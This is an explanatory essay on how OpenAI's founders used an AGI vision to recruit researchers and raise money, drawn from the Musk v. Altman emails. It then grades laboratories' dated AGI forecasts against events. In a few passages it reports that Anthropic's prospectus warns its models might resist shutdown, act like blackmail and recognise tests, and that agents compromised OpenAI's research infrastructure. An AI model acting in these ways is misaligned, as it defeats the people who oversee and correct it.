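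*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages from 2015 to 2022. In the first, from May 2015, Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, asked Elon Musk whether the firm should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". Altman thought nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so somebody other than Google should do it first. By June he had a mission (to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals), a spare building and a plan to begin with seven to ten people, but he didn't mention how they would build the AI.

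### A billion dollars

In November 2015 Greg Brockman, who was hiring OpenAI's first staff, sent Musk a draft of the launch post. Musk answered that they needed a much bigger number than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending, and proposed announcing a commitment of $1 billion. "This is real," he wrote. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

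OpenAI (2024), in a public reply to the lawsuit, said the nonprofit had received under $45 million from Musk (news reports of the trial gave $38 million) and over $90 million from other donors. OpenAI's figures add up to a little over an eighth of the $1 billion, and not far above the $100 million that Altman and Brockman first planned to raise. By one estimate in the emails, DeepMind spent about $250 million in 2016 alone, not counting computing.

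The announcement had some basis, since Musk could afford to cover the gap and had offered to. But the billion was largely his guarantee, and it lasted only as long as he got on with the others. By OpenAI's account, he held back money in 2017 during a fight over who would control the organisation. He had chosen the figure by looking at what rivals spent. OpenAI didn't begin calculating how much computing AGI might need until early 2017, more than a year after it announced the money.

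### An advertisement for researchers

Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that the opening lines were crucial because "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". He doubted that Brockman understood this, which was unfair. Brockman had written in November that the message mostly needed to appeal to researchers, or at least to the ones they wanted to hire. Musk had then asked for something aimed more at the general public.

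The founders openly offered the vision in place of some of the salary. Musk warned in his draft that the outcome was uncertain and the pay low compared with what others would offer, but added that "we believe the goal and the structure are right". Altman kept those sentences almost word for word in his own version.

OpenAI also used openness to attract recruits. In January 2016 Demis Hassabis of DeepMind wrote to Musk that releasing AI as open source would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse. (The archive blacks out the sender's name, but Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) prints the trial copy, which shows it.) Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, who had left Google to lead OpenAI's research, replied that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, but that for the time being sharing everything was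 definitely the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, answering "Yup".

Two months later a fact checker at *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman proposed to answer that this was best for the world in the short term, but that OpenAI might later hold back something dangerous. He left out that the openness also helped with hiring. Both reasons could be sincere, but this is the clearest case in the emails of the founders giving one reason in public and another in private.

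### Hiring the people who would have the ideas

On 19 February 2016 Musk wrote that he was surprised AI researchers were taking so long to work out how machines could form concepts, since it didn't sound "super hard". He wanted a significant result within six to nine months to make key people around the world take notice.

Sutskever corrected him, saying that concepts were only one of the problems. Machines also had to learn without labelled examples, apply what they learned to new tasks and keep learning throughout their lives, and they were still bad at language. "We can't build AI today because we lack key ideas," he wrote, adding that computers might be too slow as well. He thought that ideas came from top people, and that large computer clusters were worth having but less important.

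Sutskever wrote this ten weeks after the launch and was contradicting the project's main backer, so he had little reason to understate what OpenAI knew. His message is strong evidence that OpenAI had no secret method for building AGI in early 2016. It also suggests why a project without a technical plan would publish a vision. Sutskever thought the missing ideas would come from exceptional researchers, so hiring them was the nearest thing to a plan, and the vision was meant to attract them. The message does not show that the founders had deceived anyone at the launch, since their draft had called the outcome uncertain and promised no method.

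### What the vision was worth in salary

The founding team's first offers were $175,000 a year plus a small share in companies that Y Combinator backed. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers". He asked Musk whether he could raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000. He thought they were all motivated by the mission, but that a raise would be a good signal. According to Brockman, the founders gave everyone another $100,000 the day after the launch, a 57% raise, and asked each of them to promise personally to ignore counteroffers.

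Brockman set out what rivals were paying in an email of 21 February 2016.

| Researcher | Pay or offer elsewhere, per year | OpenAI's terms | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | $250,000 from DeepMind, perhaps $300,000 after bargaining | $275,000 plus stock | Joined |
| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million from Facebook, but only a spoken offer | $275,000 plus stock | Joined |
| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 at Facebook, much of it in stock | $175,000 plus a bonus of about $125,000 | "Very close to saying yes", but worried about the pay cut |
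| Ian Goodfellow | $765,000 at Google, most of it in stock | Founding team's terms, with Google expected to bid | Joined, but was back at Google by January 2018 |

After the raise, Schulman's salary alone was higher than DeepMind's whole offer, so his case is weak evidence that a mission attracts recruits. Zaremba seems to have turned down several times as much money as he accepted. Sutskever rejected $6 million a year from Google, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*, though Brockman's email lists him as a special case without giving his pay. Recruits who gave up sums like these may have done so for the vision, the colleagues, the freedom or the chance of fame, and the emails don't show how much each reason mattered.

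The founders never relied on the vision alone. When Brockman asked whether to hold firm on Tulloch's offer, Musk told him to go higher and do "whatever it takes". In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was losing people, "but pretty much only on comp". That fits the idea that the vision persuaded researchers to consider a new laboratory and accept lower pay, but that each had a limit on how much less they would take. Brockman was defending his record, though, and may have preferred to blame the budget.

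Accepting the discount turned out to be very profitable. During the 2026 trial Sutskever put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, and Brockman's was worth around $30 billion. They couldn't have counted on this in 2015, when OpenAI was a nonprofit with no shares to give. But Altman's first email had already proposed that the technology should belong to the world while the people who built it got "startup-like compensation if it works".

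### Billions for computers

In 2016 Sutskever ranked computers below ideas, but in July 2017 he gave hardware far more importance in a message to Musk and Brockman called "The business of building AGI". He wrote that OpenAI still lacked several key ideas, including how to make systems curious and how to get them to act like scientists. But he now thought researchers would find the ideas if they could run large enough experiments in seven to ten days. He compared them to physicists, who he thought would work out the universe if they had a big enough particle accelerator.

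He estimated that in as little as four years a single overnight experiment might use enough computing to produce AGI, given the right algorithm, and that finding the algorithm would take another two to four years. He said OpenAI should go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible. The processors would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million a year to run. He expected the hardware for AGI itself to cost less than $10 billion in the end.

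His private date was at least as bold as most public ones, which counts against the idea that AI leaders publish dates they don't believe. But Musk was OpenAI's biggest individual backer, so the email was also a request for money and deserves less trust than the February 2016 admission, which did not make the project look good.

The founders then spent weeks negotiating a for-profit company. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and initial control. In September Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that they feared Musk could become a dictator over AGI. They also admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and asked Altman whether AGI was his main motivation. Musk replied that he would stop paying until they committed to stay with the nonprofit, saying that otherwise he was a fool giving them "free funding" for a start-up.

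Being a nonprofit seems to have had some value for fundraising. Shivon Zilis, who passed messages between Musk and the others, reported that a possible donor named Holden disliked the move to a for-profit. Holden had hinted at more money if OpenAI remained a nonprofit, and Altman mentioned $100 million, though nobody had committed to it. Brockman and Sutskever thought they could raise hundreds of millions in donations, while Altman was confident only of tens of millions.

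Four months later, in January 2018, Musk told them that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google". Brockman's answer contains the most direct evidence in the archive that a date for AGI helped to raise money:

- He and Sutskever could convince "reputable people" that AGI might really arrive within ten years.
- Those people had some appetite for making donations.
- They had a "very large appetite" for making investments.

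The same prediction was therefore much more useful to OpenAI if the listener could own part of the result. Brockman also called the moral high ground "our biggest tool", and the first way he listed to keep it was to try to remain a nonprofit. Fourteen months later, OpenAI created a for-profit arm.

Some funders wanted more ordinary benefits than AGI. In 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million if it would help promote Microsoft's cloud services. Musk said the terms made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the demand for promotion. In March 2018 Zilis reported that four or five large companies were willing to invest with a limit on their returns, apparently "just for access reasons".

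Altman sent Musk a draft of the announcement of OpenAI's new company in March 2019. According to the draft, OpenAI expected to need "many billions of dollars" for cloud computing, supercomputers and staff, and had been unable to raise that much as a nonprofit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would own anything beyond that. OpenAI hoped to work out how to make money only after it had created safe AGI. Altman told Musk that all the investors were clear "they should never expect a profit", and they signed papers putting the company's charter ahead of their returns. Altman was already discussing a multi-billion-dollar investment with somebody else.

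### What the court decided

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves through OpenAI's for-profit arm, and Microsoft of helping them. After a three-week trial in Oakland, a jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the claims on 18 May 2026, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Musk had three years to sue over the charitable trust and two over unjust enrichment (The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*). The cut-off dates were therefore August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

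The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had misled its donors. Musk correctly pointed this out after the verdict and said he would appeal, but no ruling supported his further claim that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity.

Whether Musk's donations committed OpenAI to remaining a nonprofit would have been hard to settle. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the donations came with no such commitment and that Musk had himself pushed for a for-profit (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). The 2015 launch post does not contain the word "charity" (Emirates 24/7, 2026, *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*). But the founders' draft of that post described OpenAI as a nonprofit with no obligation to make money, and when the talks with Musk collapsed in 2017, Altman wrote that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Musk testified that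 he had been a fool and had given the others free funding to create a start-up. He had used almost the same words in a 2017 email, which probably weakened his argument that he found out much later.

### What emails chosen by litigants can prove

The evidence at the trial included hundreds of pages of emails, texts and meeting notes, as well as Brockman's diaries. Such records can prove what someone wrote and when. They are much weaker evidence that something was never discussed, because the founders also talked by phone and in person. In December 2018 Altman offered to discuss fundraising and hardware with Musk but said he "would prefer not to put either of those in email".

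Each side also quotes what helps it. In its 2024 reply, OpenAI quoted Musk's promise to cover whatever others didn't provide, but used an ellipsis in place of the words "This is real", which make him sound more serious about paying. It also quoted Sutskever on becoming less open, but ended the quotation just before the clause about recruitment. Readers of the post would have learned that Musk had agreed to less openness, but not that Sutskever valued openness partly as a way to hire people.

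Remarks that mattered to neither side's case are safer evidence. The lawyers were arguing about promises to donors and who knew what, and when, so they had no obvious reason to select the salary figures or Sutskever's list of missing ideas to make a point about AGI visions. Even so, all of this evidence comes from one laboratory, whose founders fell out and sued. DeepMind and Anthropic may have recruited and raised money differently.

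### Raising money without a product

The sums grew enormously once OpenAI had a product to sell. Your AI Reference (2026) reports that it raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. The $122 billion was about 900 times the total the nonprofit had raised in donations. But the investors may simply have wanted a share of ChatGPT, as Microsoft and SoftBank may have when they invested billions earlier.

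Laboratories with nothing to sell are a better test of whether a vision attracts money. After leaving OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, announcing that its only product would be a safe superintelligence. The company raised $1 billion that September and another $2 billion in April 2025. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in 2025 before it released a product. Neither company had sales to attract investors, but the investors may have been backing the founders rather than the vision. Sutskever had helped build the systems that made OpenAI famous. He was also important to OpenAI's backers in 2015. When Altman warned Musk about DeepMind's counteroffers on the day OpenAI launched, Musk first asked whether "Ilya" had come back with a solid yes.

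Belsunces Gonçalves argues that venture capital firms seek out companies with no immediate profits but the potential for radical growth. If so, a company with a large vision could raise money without much trouble even if it had no product. The paper doesn't measure how much a vision changes the amount raised.

Hiring would be easier to measure. A laboratory could send similar candidates the same job offer, describe its mission in only half the letters, and compare how many in each group accept and at what salary. Brockman's email is a crude substitute because it covers only a few people whom one recruiter chose to mention, all of whom had heard the pitch.

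### The prospectus and the essays

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, above its original range of $70 to $78. The sale raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Like OpenAI's first investors, the buyers accepted a subordinate position. Ordinary shareholders will never hold more than 49.9% of the votes, because a single share controlled by the seven founders carries the rest. But Anthropic also had roughly $33 billion of revenue in nine months, so the share price is poor evidence that a vision attracts investors.

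Anthropic's prospectus shows how a laboratory describes AGI-like systems when securities law applies to its words. The company uses the term "Powerful AI", which it says "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril* reports. It commits to developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, which it calls its "Company Purpose", a term that appears 42 times. But it tells investors that it "cannot assure" them it will achieve this purpose (Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026)).

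Anthropic's risk section takes up 93 of the 335 pages, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI and listed in June. Anthropic warns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers don't take enough care. It also says its models might resist shutdown or behave in ways resembling blackmail, and that it can't fully check how safe they are because they may recognise when they are being tested.

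Essays and public warnings from Anthropic's leaders cover much of the same ground in a different tone. In January 2026 Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was "about to be handed almost unimaginable power" and was entering a "turbulent and inevitable" rite of passage. The essay put powerful AI within one to two years, according to Wallstreetcn's *Human civilization faces the most severe test!* (2026). Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that in September he warned that within six to twelve months AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the whole internet. That month an Anthropic researcher quit, accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10% (Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026)).

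Readers disagree about whether the prospectus is alarming or bland. A Los Angeles Times columnist found it extraordinary that a company would warn investors it was playing with fire. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, always in the passive voice, and was trying to sound like a normal company. Both have a point, because the columnist was comparing the prospectus with those of other companies, while Mowshowitz was comparing it with what Anthropic says elsewhere.

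The warnings are only modest evidence that Anthropic believes them. A company that leaves out a risk may face lawsuits from shareholders, while including one does it little harm. Long lists are common, as the IPO specialist Jay Ritter told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But Anthropic told prospective investors that its products might endanger humanity, which is consistent with what it tells everyone else.

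Anthropic is less consistent about speed. In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that AI was heading towards designing and training its own successors. They urged an industry-wide pause, just as the company prepared to go public (Fortune (2026)). Clark told reporters that the motive for such writing had always been to "tell the whole story", though Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) also saw brand-building in it. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making AI that improves itself the core of the business plan, with Anthropic expecting to lose to its rivals without it. He understands Anthropic to be willing to slow down only if everyone else does, which would make the two positions compatible. The call for a pause would then be sincere, but it would require very little of Anthropic unless the rest of the industry agreed.

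Spending would be a better guide to how far the purpose governs the company. In the draft prospectus, Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive" but gave no figure for it, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The company had said separately that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing power in one sample week in July.

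## Dated goals of the large laboratories, checked against events

The people who run the large laboratories have been bolder in blog posts, interviews and livestreams than Anthropic was in its prospectus, and some of the dates they gave have now passed. Headlines tend to leave out the hedges and definitions that came with those dates, so a fair check has to start from what each person first said.

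### Legg's forecast of 2009

By the end of 2009 Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind the next year, had been predicting for a decade that roughly human-level AGI would arrive in 2025. He tried to be more precise in his annual review of predictions, the blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009). His most likely year was still 2025, but his mean was 2028 because he gave some probability to the 2030s. He put a 90% chance on its arriving between 2018 and 2036.

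Supercomputers had been speeding up exponentially for decades, and he expected them to reach about 10^18 calculations a second by 2020. He therefore thought that hardware would no longer be the obstacle and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. There were hints from neuroscience, such as evidence that the brain learns from rewards in much the same way as some computer programs. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce models that could fill the role of the cortex, which he called the toughest part.

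The hardware forecast was about two years early, since no machine passed that speed on the standard benchmark until 2022. The guess about algorithms was broadly right. Most of the techniques he listed, such as deep belief networks, fell out of use, but large neural networks trained to predict their input became the leading approach.

Legg's forecast gave AGI only a small chance of arriving in 2025 itself. If the curve was roughly bell-shaped, with 90% of the probability spread over 18 years, even the peak year had only about a 7% chance. The forecast therefore did not fail when 2025 ended without AGI.

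He left a 10% chance that AGI would arrive outside his range. If he split that evenly, he gave 5% to the years before 2018 and 5% to the years after 2036. If there is still no AGI in January 2037, the forecast will look bad but won't be strictly refuted, because he allowed for that possibility. One forecast can't show whether a person's 90% ranges are reliable. It can only be compared with a rival forecast that gave a different probability to what happened.

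Carl Shulman, commenting on the post, challenged the width of the range. He argued that if people with similar brains and knowledge gave very different dates, Legg needed a good explanation of why they were wrong before he could be 90% sure. Legg answered that few people followed both theoretical neuroscience and AGI, and that those he had asked mostly agreed with him, though he admitted that this was probably a biased sample. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in both AI and neuroscience, who disagreed very strongly. Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right." Shulman had the better argument, because Legg had no strong reason to discount the people who disagreed. But Legg's range looks much more sensible in 2026 than it must have then.

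The post's bigger weakness is that it contains no test for "roughly human level". Legg also predicted that sceptics would deny AGI had happened when it did. That was shrewd, given the arguments over GPT-6 Astra, but it makes the forecast harder to score, because a believer can count their denials as part of what Legg foresaw.

### Is "minimal AGI" the same target?

Legg has since restated his forecast in an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he gives even odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects "full AGI" three to six years after that. It would cover everything human minds can do, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies.

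His old phrase, "roughly human level", fits minimal AGI better. If he meant that, his forecast has hardly moved, because a curve with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028 has its median at about 2027. If he meant full AGI, his date is now several years later, between 2031 and 2034, which is still within his original range. The 2009 post doesn't make clear which he meant.

Legg's 2028 date also implies either that progress had gone better than he expected or that the target had become easier. By 2026 the early part of his probability curve had passed without AGI. On a smooth curve fitted to his 2009 figures, that alone should have moved the even-odds date to about 2030, but he kept nearly the same date.

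The later version does include a test. An AI system would first have to pass a broad set of typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people with full access to every detail of the system would then spend months searching for a weakness, and would have to find none. This is a much better criterion than anything in the 2009 post because the testers would be trying to find failures, but it depends on a company giving them access.

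### An intern by September 2026

OpenAI announced the most specific goals of any large laboratory in a livestream on 28 October 2025. Sam Altman said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). The presenters added that they "may be completely wrong" about the dates, according to *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research*. In a written summary, Altman called the systems an "automated AI research intern" and a "true automated AI researcher" and said they would run on hundreds of thousands of graphics processors.

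OpenAI held the livestream on the day it announced that it had become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Storyboard18's *OpenAI aims to build a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* notes that the change gave OpenAI more freedom to raise capital. OpenAI had also committed to computing that would cost about $1.4 trillion over the years, and a timetable for automated researchers gave investors a reason to pay for it. The timing doesn't show that OpenAI made up the dates for investors, and Altman gave another reason for publishing them. In a statement quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025), he wrote, "We may totally fail at this goal," but said the potential effects were so large that the public had an interest in knowing.

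OpenAI described both goals several times over the following year, and the descriptions changed.

| Who and when | The intern, due September 2026 | The researcher, due March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist, October 2025 | Would significantly speed up human research | Fully autonomous, able to run its own research projects |
| Pachocki, March 2026 | Takes on delegated tasks that would take a person a few days | Many agents that independently tackle complex problems in the sciences, economics and politics |
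| OpenAI, 6 September 2026 | Carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including tasks of a few days | Works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment |

The October versions are from The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, and the March versions are from its *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. The 6 September versions are from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in which the company announced that it had reached the first goal.

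Pachocki had used nearly the same words as the "few days" in the September definition six months before the deadline, so that phrase was not an afterthought. But the goal was first described by its effect, faster research, and later by what the system can do, which is easier to show. The words "well-defined" and "under human direction" appeared only when the goal fell due, and the definition no longer included the hundreds of thousands of processors.

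### Marking its own work

Most of the evidence in the September post is about how much OpenAI's researchers used agents. By mid-August the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. Before June they had run for less time than the humans worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at list prices, and one in ten used more than $7,000.

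An agent that spends eight hours making no progress adds as much to the 3.1 figure as one that fixes a serious bug. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) interprets the figure as the amount of work that OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. OpenAI warned that such numbers are easy to collect but hard to interpret, and that research as a whole probably wouldn't speed up as fast as the numbers rose.

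The best evidence in the post is the agents' success rates on tasks that researchers gave them. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The classifier also left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which would inflate the success rates if failures are harder to recognise than successes.

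OpenAI's November sequel, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), reports how often agents succeeded without human help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, they had an estimated success rate of 79% at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

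The goal concerned tasks that take a few days, and neither set of headline figures covers tasks that long. As a rough guess, if a three-day task were three such jobs in a row, and an agent had an independent 35% chance at each, it would finish about 4% of three-day tasks alone. The real figure is probably higher, because an agent that succeeds at one job is usually more likely to succeed at the next. It would be higher still if a researcher corrected the agent along the way.

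Whether OpenAI met its goal depends on the wording. It probably met the September version, because a system that sometimes completes multi-day tasks with regular help would satisfy that definition. It is less clear that it met the version Pachocki gave in March, because people usually delegate a task in order to stop thinking about it. On October's version, many of OpenAI's researchers believe that the agents have sped up their work, but the company's figures don't show how much faster research has become.

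Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. It also notes, in OpenAI's favour, that human interns need a lot of managing too. Both points are right. But "intern-level" is a vague standard, because interns vary so much that almost any useful assistant is better than some of them. In July 2026 an OpenAI researcher was already saying that GPT-5.6 did AI research better than most human interns (Palazzolo, *OpenAI Researcher Says GPT-5.6 is Better at AI Research*).

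A direct comparison with people would have been more convincing, and OpenAI published something close to one in November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. That is a higher bar than an intern, but the result is an opinion poll of 28 people who all work for OpenAI.

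There is some reason to trust OpenAI's account. The company volunteered the intervention rate and published unflattering November figures for unaided work. It also reported that pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas they identified in GPT-6 Astra, though one researcher credited Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) stresses another of OpenAI's own caveats, that researchers changed which tasks they gave to agents over the year. Better choices may therefore account for part of the improvement.

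Self-grading can mislead even when everyone involved is honest, because the people who choose the definition already know roughly what the system can do. An alternative is outside assessment, such as METR's of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. But METR ran no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Laboratories also measure different things, so nobody can tell from their figures which company is nearer to an automated researcher. By Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises, and Claude supplied some of the ratings.

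### A researcher by March 2028

The second goal is much more important, and its wording has already changed. In October 2025 OpenAI planned a fully autonomous AI researcher, which Pachocki described as a tool that would form hypotheses, run experiments and write up the results. By September 2026 OpenAI was aiming for a system "that can work under human supervision", and the only fields it named were deep learning and alignment (the work of making AI systems act as people intend).

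This may be more a clarification than a retreat. Even in March, when Pachocki imagined "a whole research lab in a data center", he said that people should stay in charge and set the goals. Many readers would also welcome a promise of supervision, since an unsupervised AI that builds better AI is what worries safety researchers most. Still, in March 2028, a system that runs large machine learning projects and needs a person to approve each stage would meet the September version of the goal but not the October one.

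OpenAI wrote in September that it was making "strong progress" towards the goal. The most relevant fact it published was that high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. In November, researchers complained that agents lacked "research taste", a sense of which experiments are worth running. Agents may acquire it quickly, and one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

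The goal also has an unstated condition. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop development if it finds an unacceptable safety risk, and it has done so once. In July 2026, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release. If something similar makes the company miss March 2028, it will have a respectable reason, but outsiders will find it hard to tell a safety postponement from an ordinary delay. It would help if OpenAI said now what would justify a postponement.

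### Dates from Altman, Amodei, Musk and Hassabis

Chief executives have also given dates without a research programme attached to them.

| Who and when | What they said | Due | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce | End of 2025 | Late |
| Altman, October 2025 | AI may make small discoveries in 2026 and perhaps big ones in 2028 | 2026 and 2028 | Ahead of schedule in mathematics |
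| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will be writing 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed, on the natural reading |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 | Undecided |
| Elon Musk, March 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Demis Hassabis, 2025 | AGI in five to ten years | 2030–35 | Undecided |

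AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public scorecard, gave similar verdicts in August. It marked Altman's prediction about agents, Amodei's about code and Musk's as missed, and Hassabis's as pending.

Altman's prediction about agents can't strictly be false, because he wrote only that we "may" see them. Some companies did put agents to work in 2025. His stronger claim, that agents would change what companies produce, can be checked at OpenAI. At the start of 2026, its median researcher by usage was using coding agents "only in modest amounts". If agents hadn't transformed a typical researcher's work at a company that sells them, they probably hadn't transformed much at an ordinary company such as an insurer. By the summer they had changed work at OpenAI a great deal, so his prediction was perhaps half a year early for his own staff.

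Altman was too cautious about discoveries. In October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal versions that a computer can check. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, but the rest included important work, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November with help from AI. These are big discoveries, and they came more than a year before the date he had given for big ones.

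Amodei made the prediction about code at the Council on Foreign Relations and didn't say whose code he meant. That October he argued that it had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. Perhaps it had, but those were among the heaviest users of AI in the world. A listener in March would have thought of programmers in general, and for them the prediction was wrong. Counting lines can also overstate the AI's role, since an AI can type 90% of the lines in a project while a person decides what all of them should do.

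"Powerful AI" is better defined. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work on its own for hours, days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. The forecast dates have moved slightly later. The essay said powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 to expect it in late 2026 or early 2027, and in January 2026 Amodei gave a range of one to two years, which extends to early 2028.

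As of December 2026, AI has probably met the part of the definition about intellect in mathematics, but it has made less progress on long independent work. An agent that fails most day-long research tasks when working alone does not yet fit Amodei's description of a "country of geniuses". Anthropic's figures may have improved since August, and the company's forecast has some months left, but AI would have to improve very quickly over the winter to meet it.

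Musk offered no test for his forecast, but at the end of 2025 AI systems still lacked lasting memory and failed at ordinary jobs that many people can do. In January 2026 he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and no later than 2027, so the new date was about as far away as the old one had been when he gave it.

Hassabis has moved in the opposite direction. In 2025 he estimated that AGI was five to ten years away, which meant 2030 to 2035. In 2026 he estimated two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. Forecasters should revise their estimates as evidence arrives, though a chief executive also has commercial reasons to sound closer to the goal. Because his definition of AGI is demanding, his forecast is more likely than most to be wrong, and it will be more impressive if it comes true.

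### What makes a goal checkable

One prediction on the Ledger's list was easy to settle. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, bet on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The Olympiad publishes the score needed for gold, and neither bettor had written the exam or could change the threshold. In 2025 the threshold was 35 out of 42. Google DeepMind's system scored 35, and Yudkowsky won.

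Outside graders can also make mistakes. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The Ledger marks this as missed because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That is good evidence against the advice, but it doesn't show whether a program could read scans better than a radiologist by 2021, because hospitals might keep hiring radiologists for many other reasons. The Ledger replaced a question about ability with one about employment, much as the meaning of "intern-level" shifted from speeding up research to completing tasks.

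OpenAI could still make its 2028 goal checkable, but it would have to say how long the projects are, what share of them the system must finish, and how much help people may give. Someone outside the company would choose the projects, preferably from work that human researchers had also done, and reviewers would compare the results without knowing which came from the system. OpenAI would need to settle these terms well before March 2028. METR has shown that a laboratory can give outsiders access, even if it then redacts part of their findings.

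A goal this precise might give competitors a clue to OpenAI's methods, so a vague goal doesn't prove that the company fears being shown to be wrong.

### What a public date buys, and what it costs to miss one

A shared date can unite an organisation. In 2020 MIT Technology Review's *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI’s bid to save the world* reported that OpenAI's employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive, and that half of them thought it likely within 15 years. Most saw the vote as a fun way to bond, but a laboratory that holds one has clearly recruited people who take the question seriously. According to the article, the company's story of safe and shared AGI "plays well with investors and the media". The 2025 goals may do more for recruitment, because Altman called them the "core thrust" of the research programme, so candidates know what they would be working on. No one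 has published evidence that the dates persuaded anybody to join.

Announcing a date for AGI used to be riskier. Legg, then at University College London, wrote in 2009 that most of the AGI researchers he knew left the term "AGI" out of their papers for fear that other academics would call them cranks. By 2025 a chief executive could name a target month for building an automated scientist during a livestream about corporate structure.

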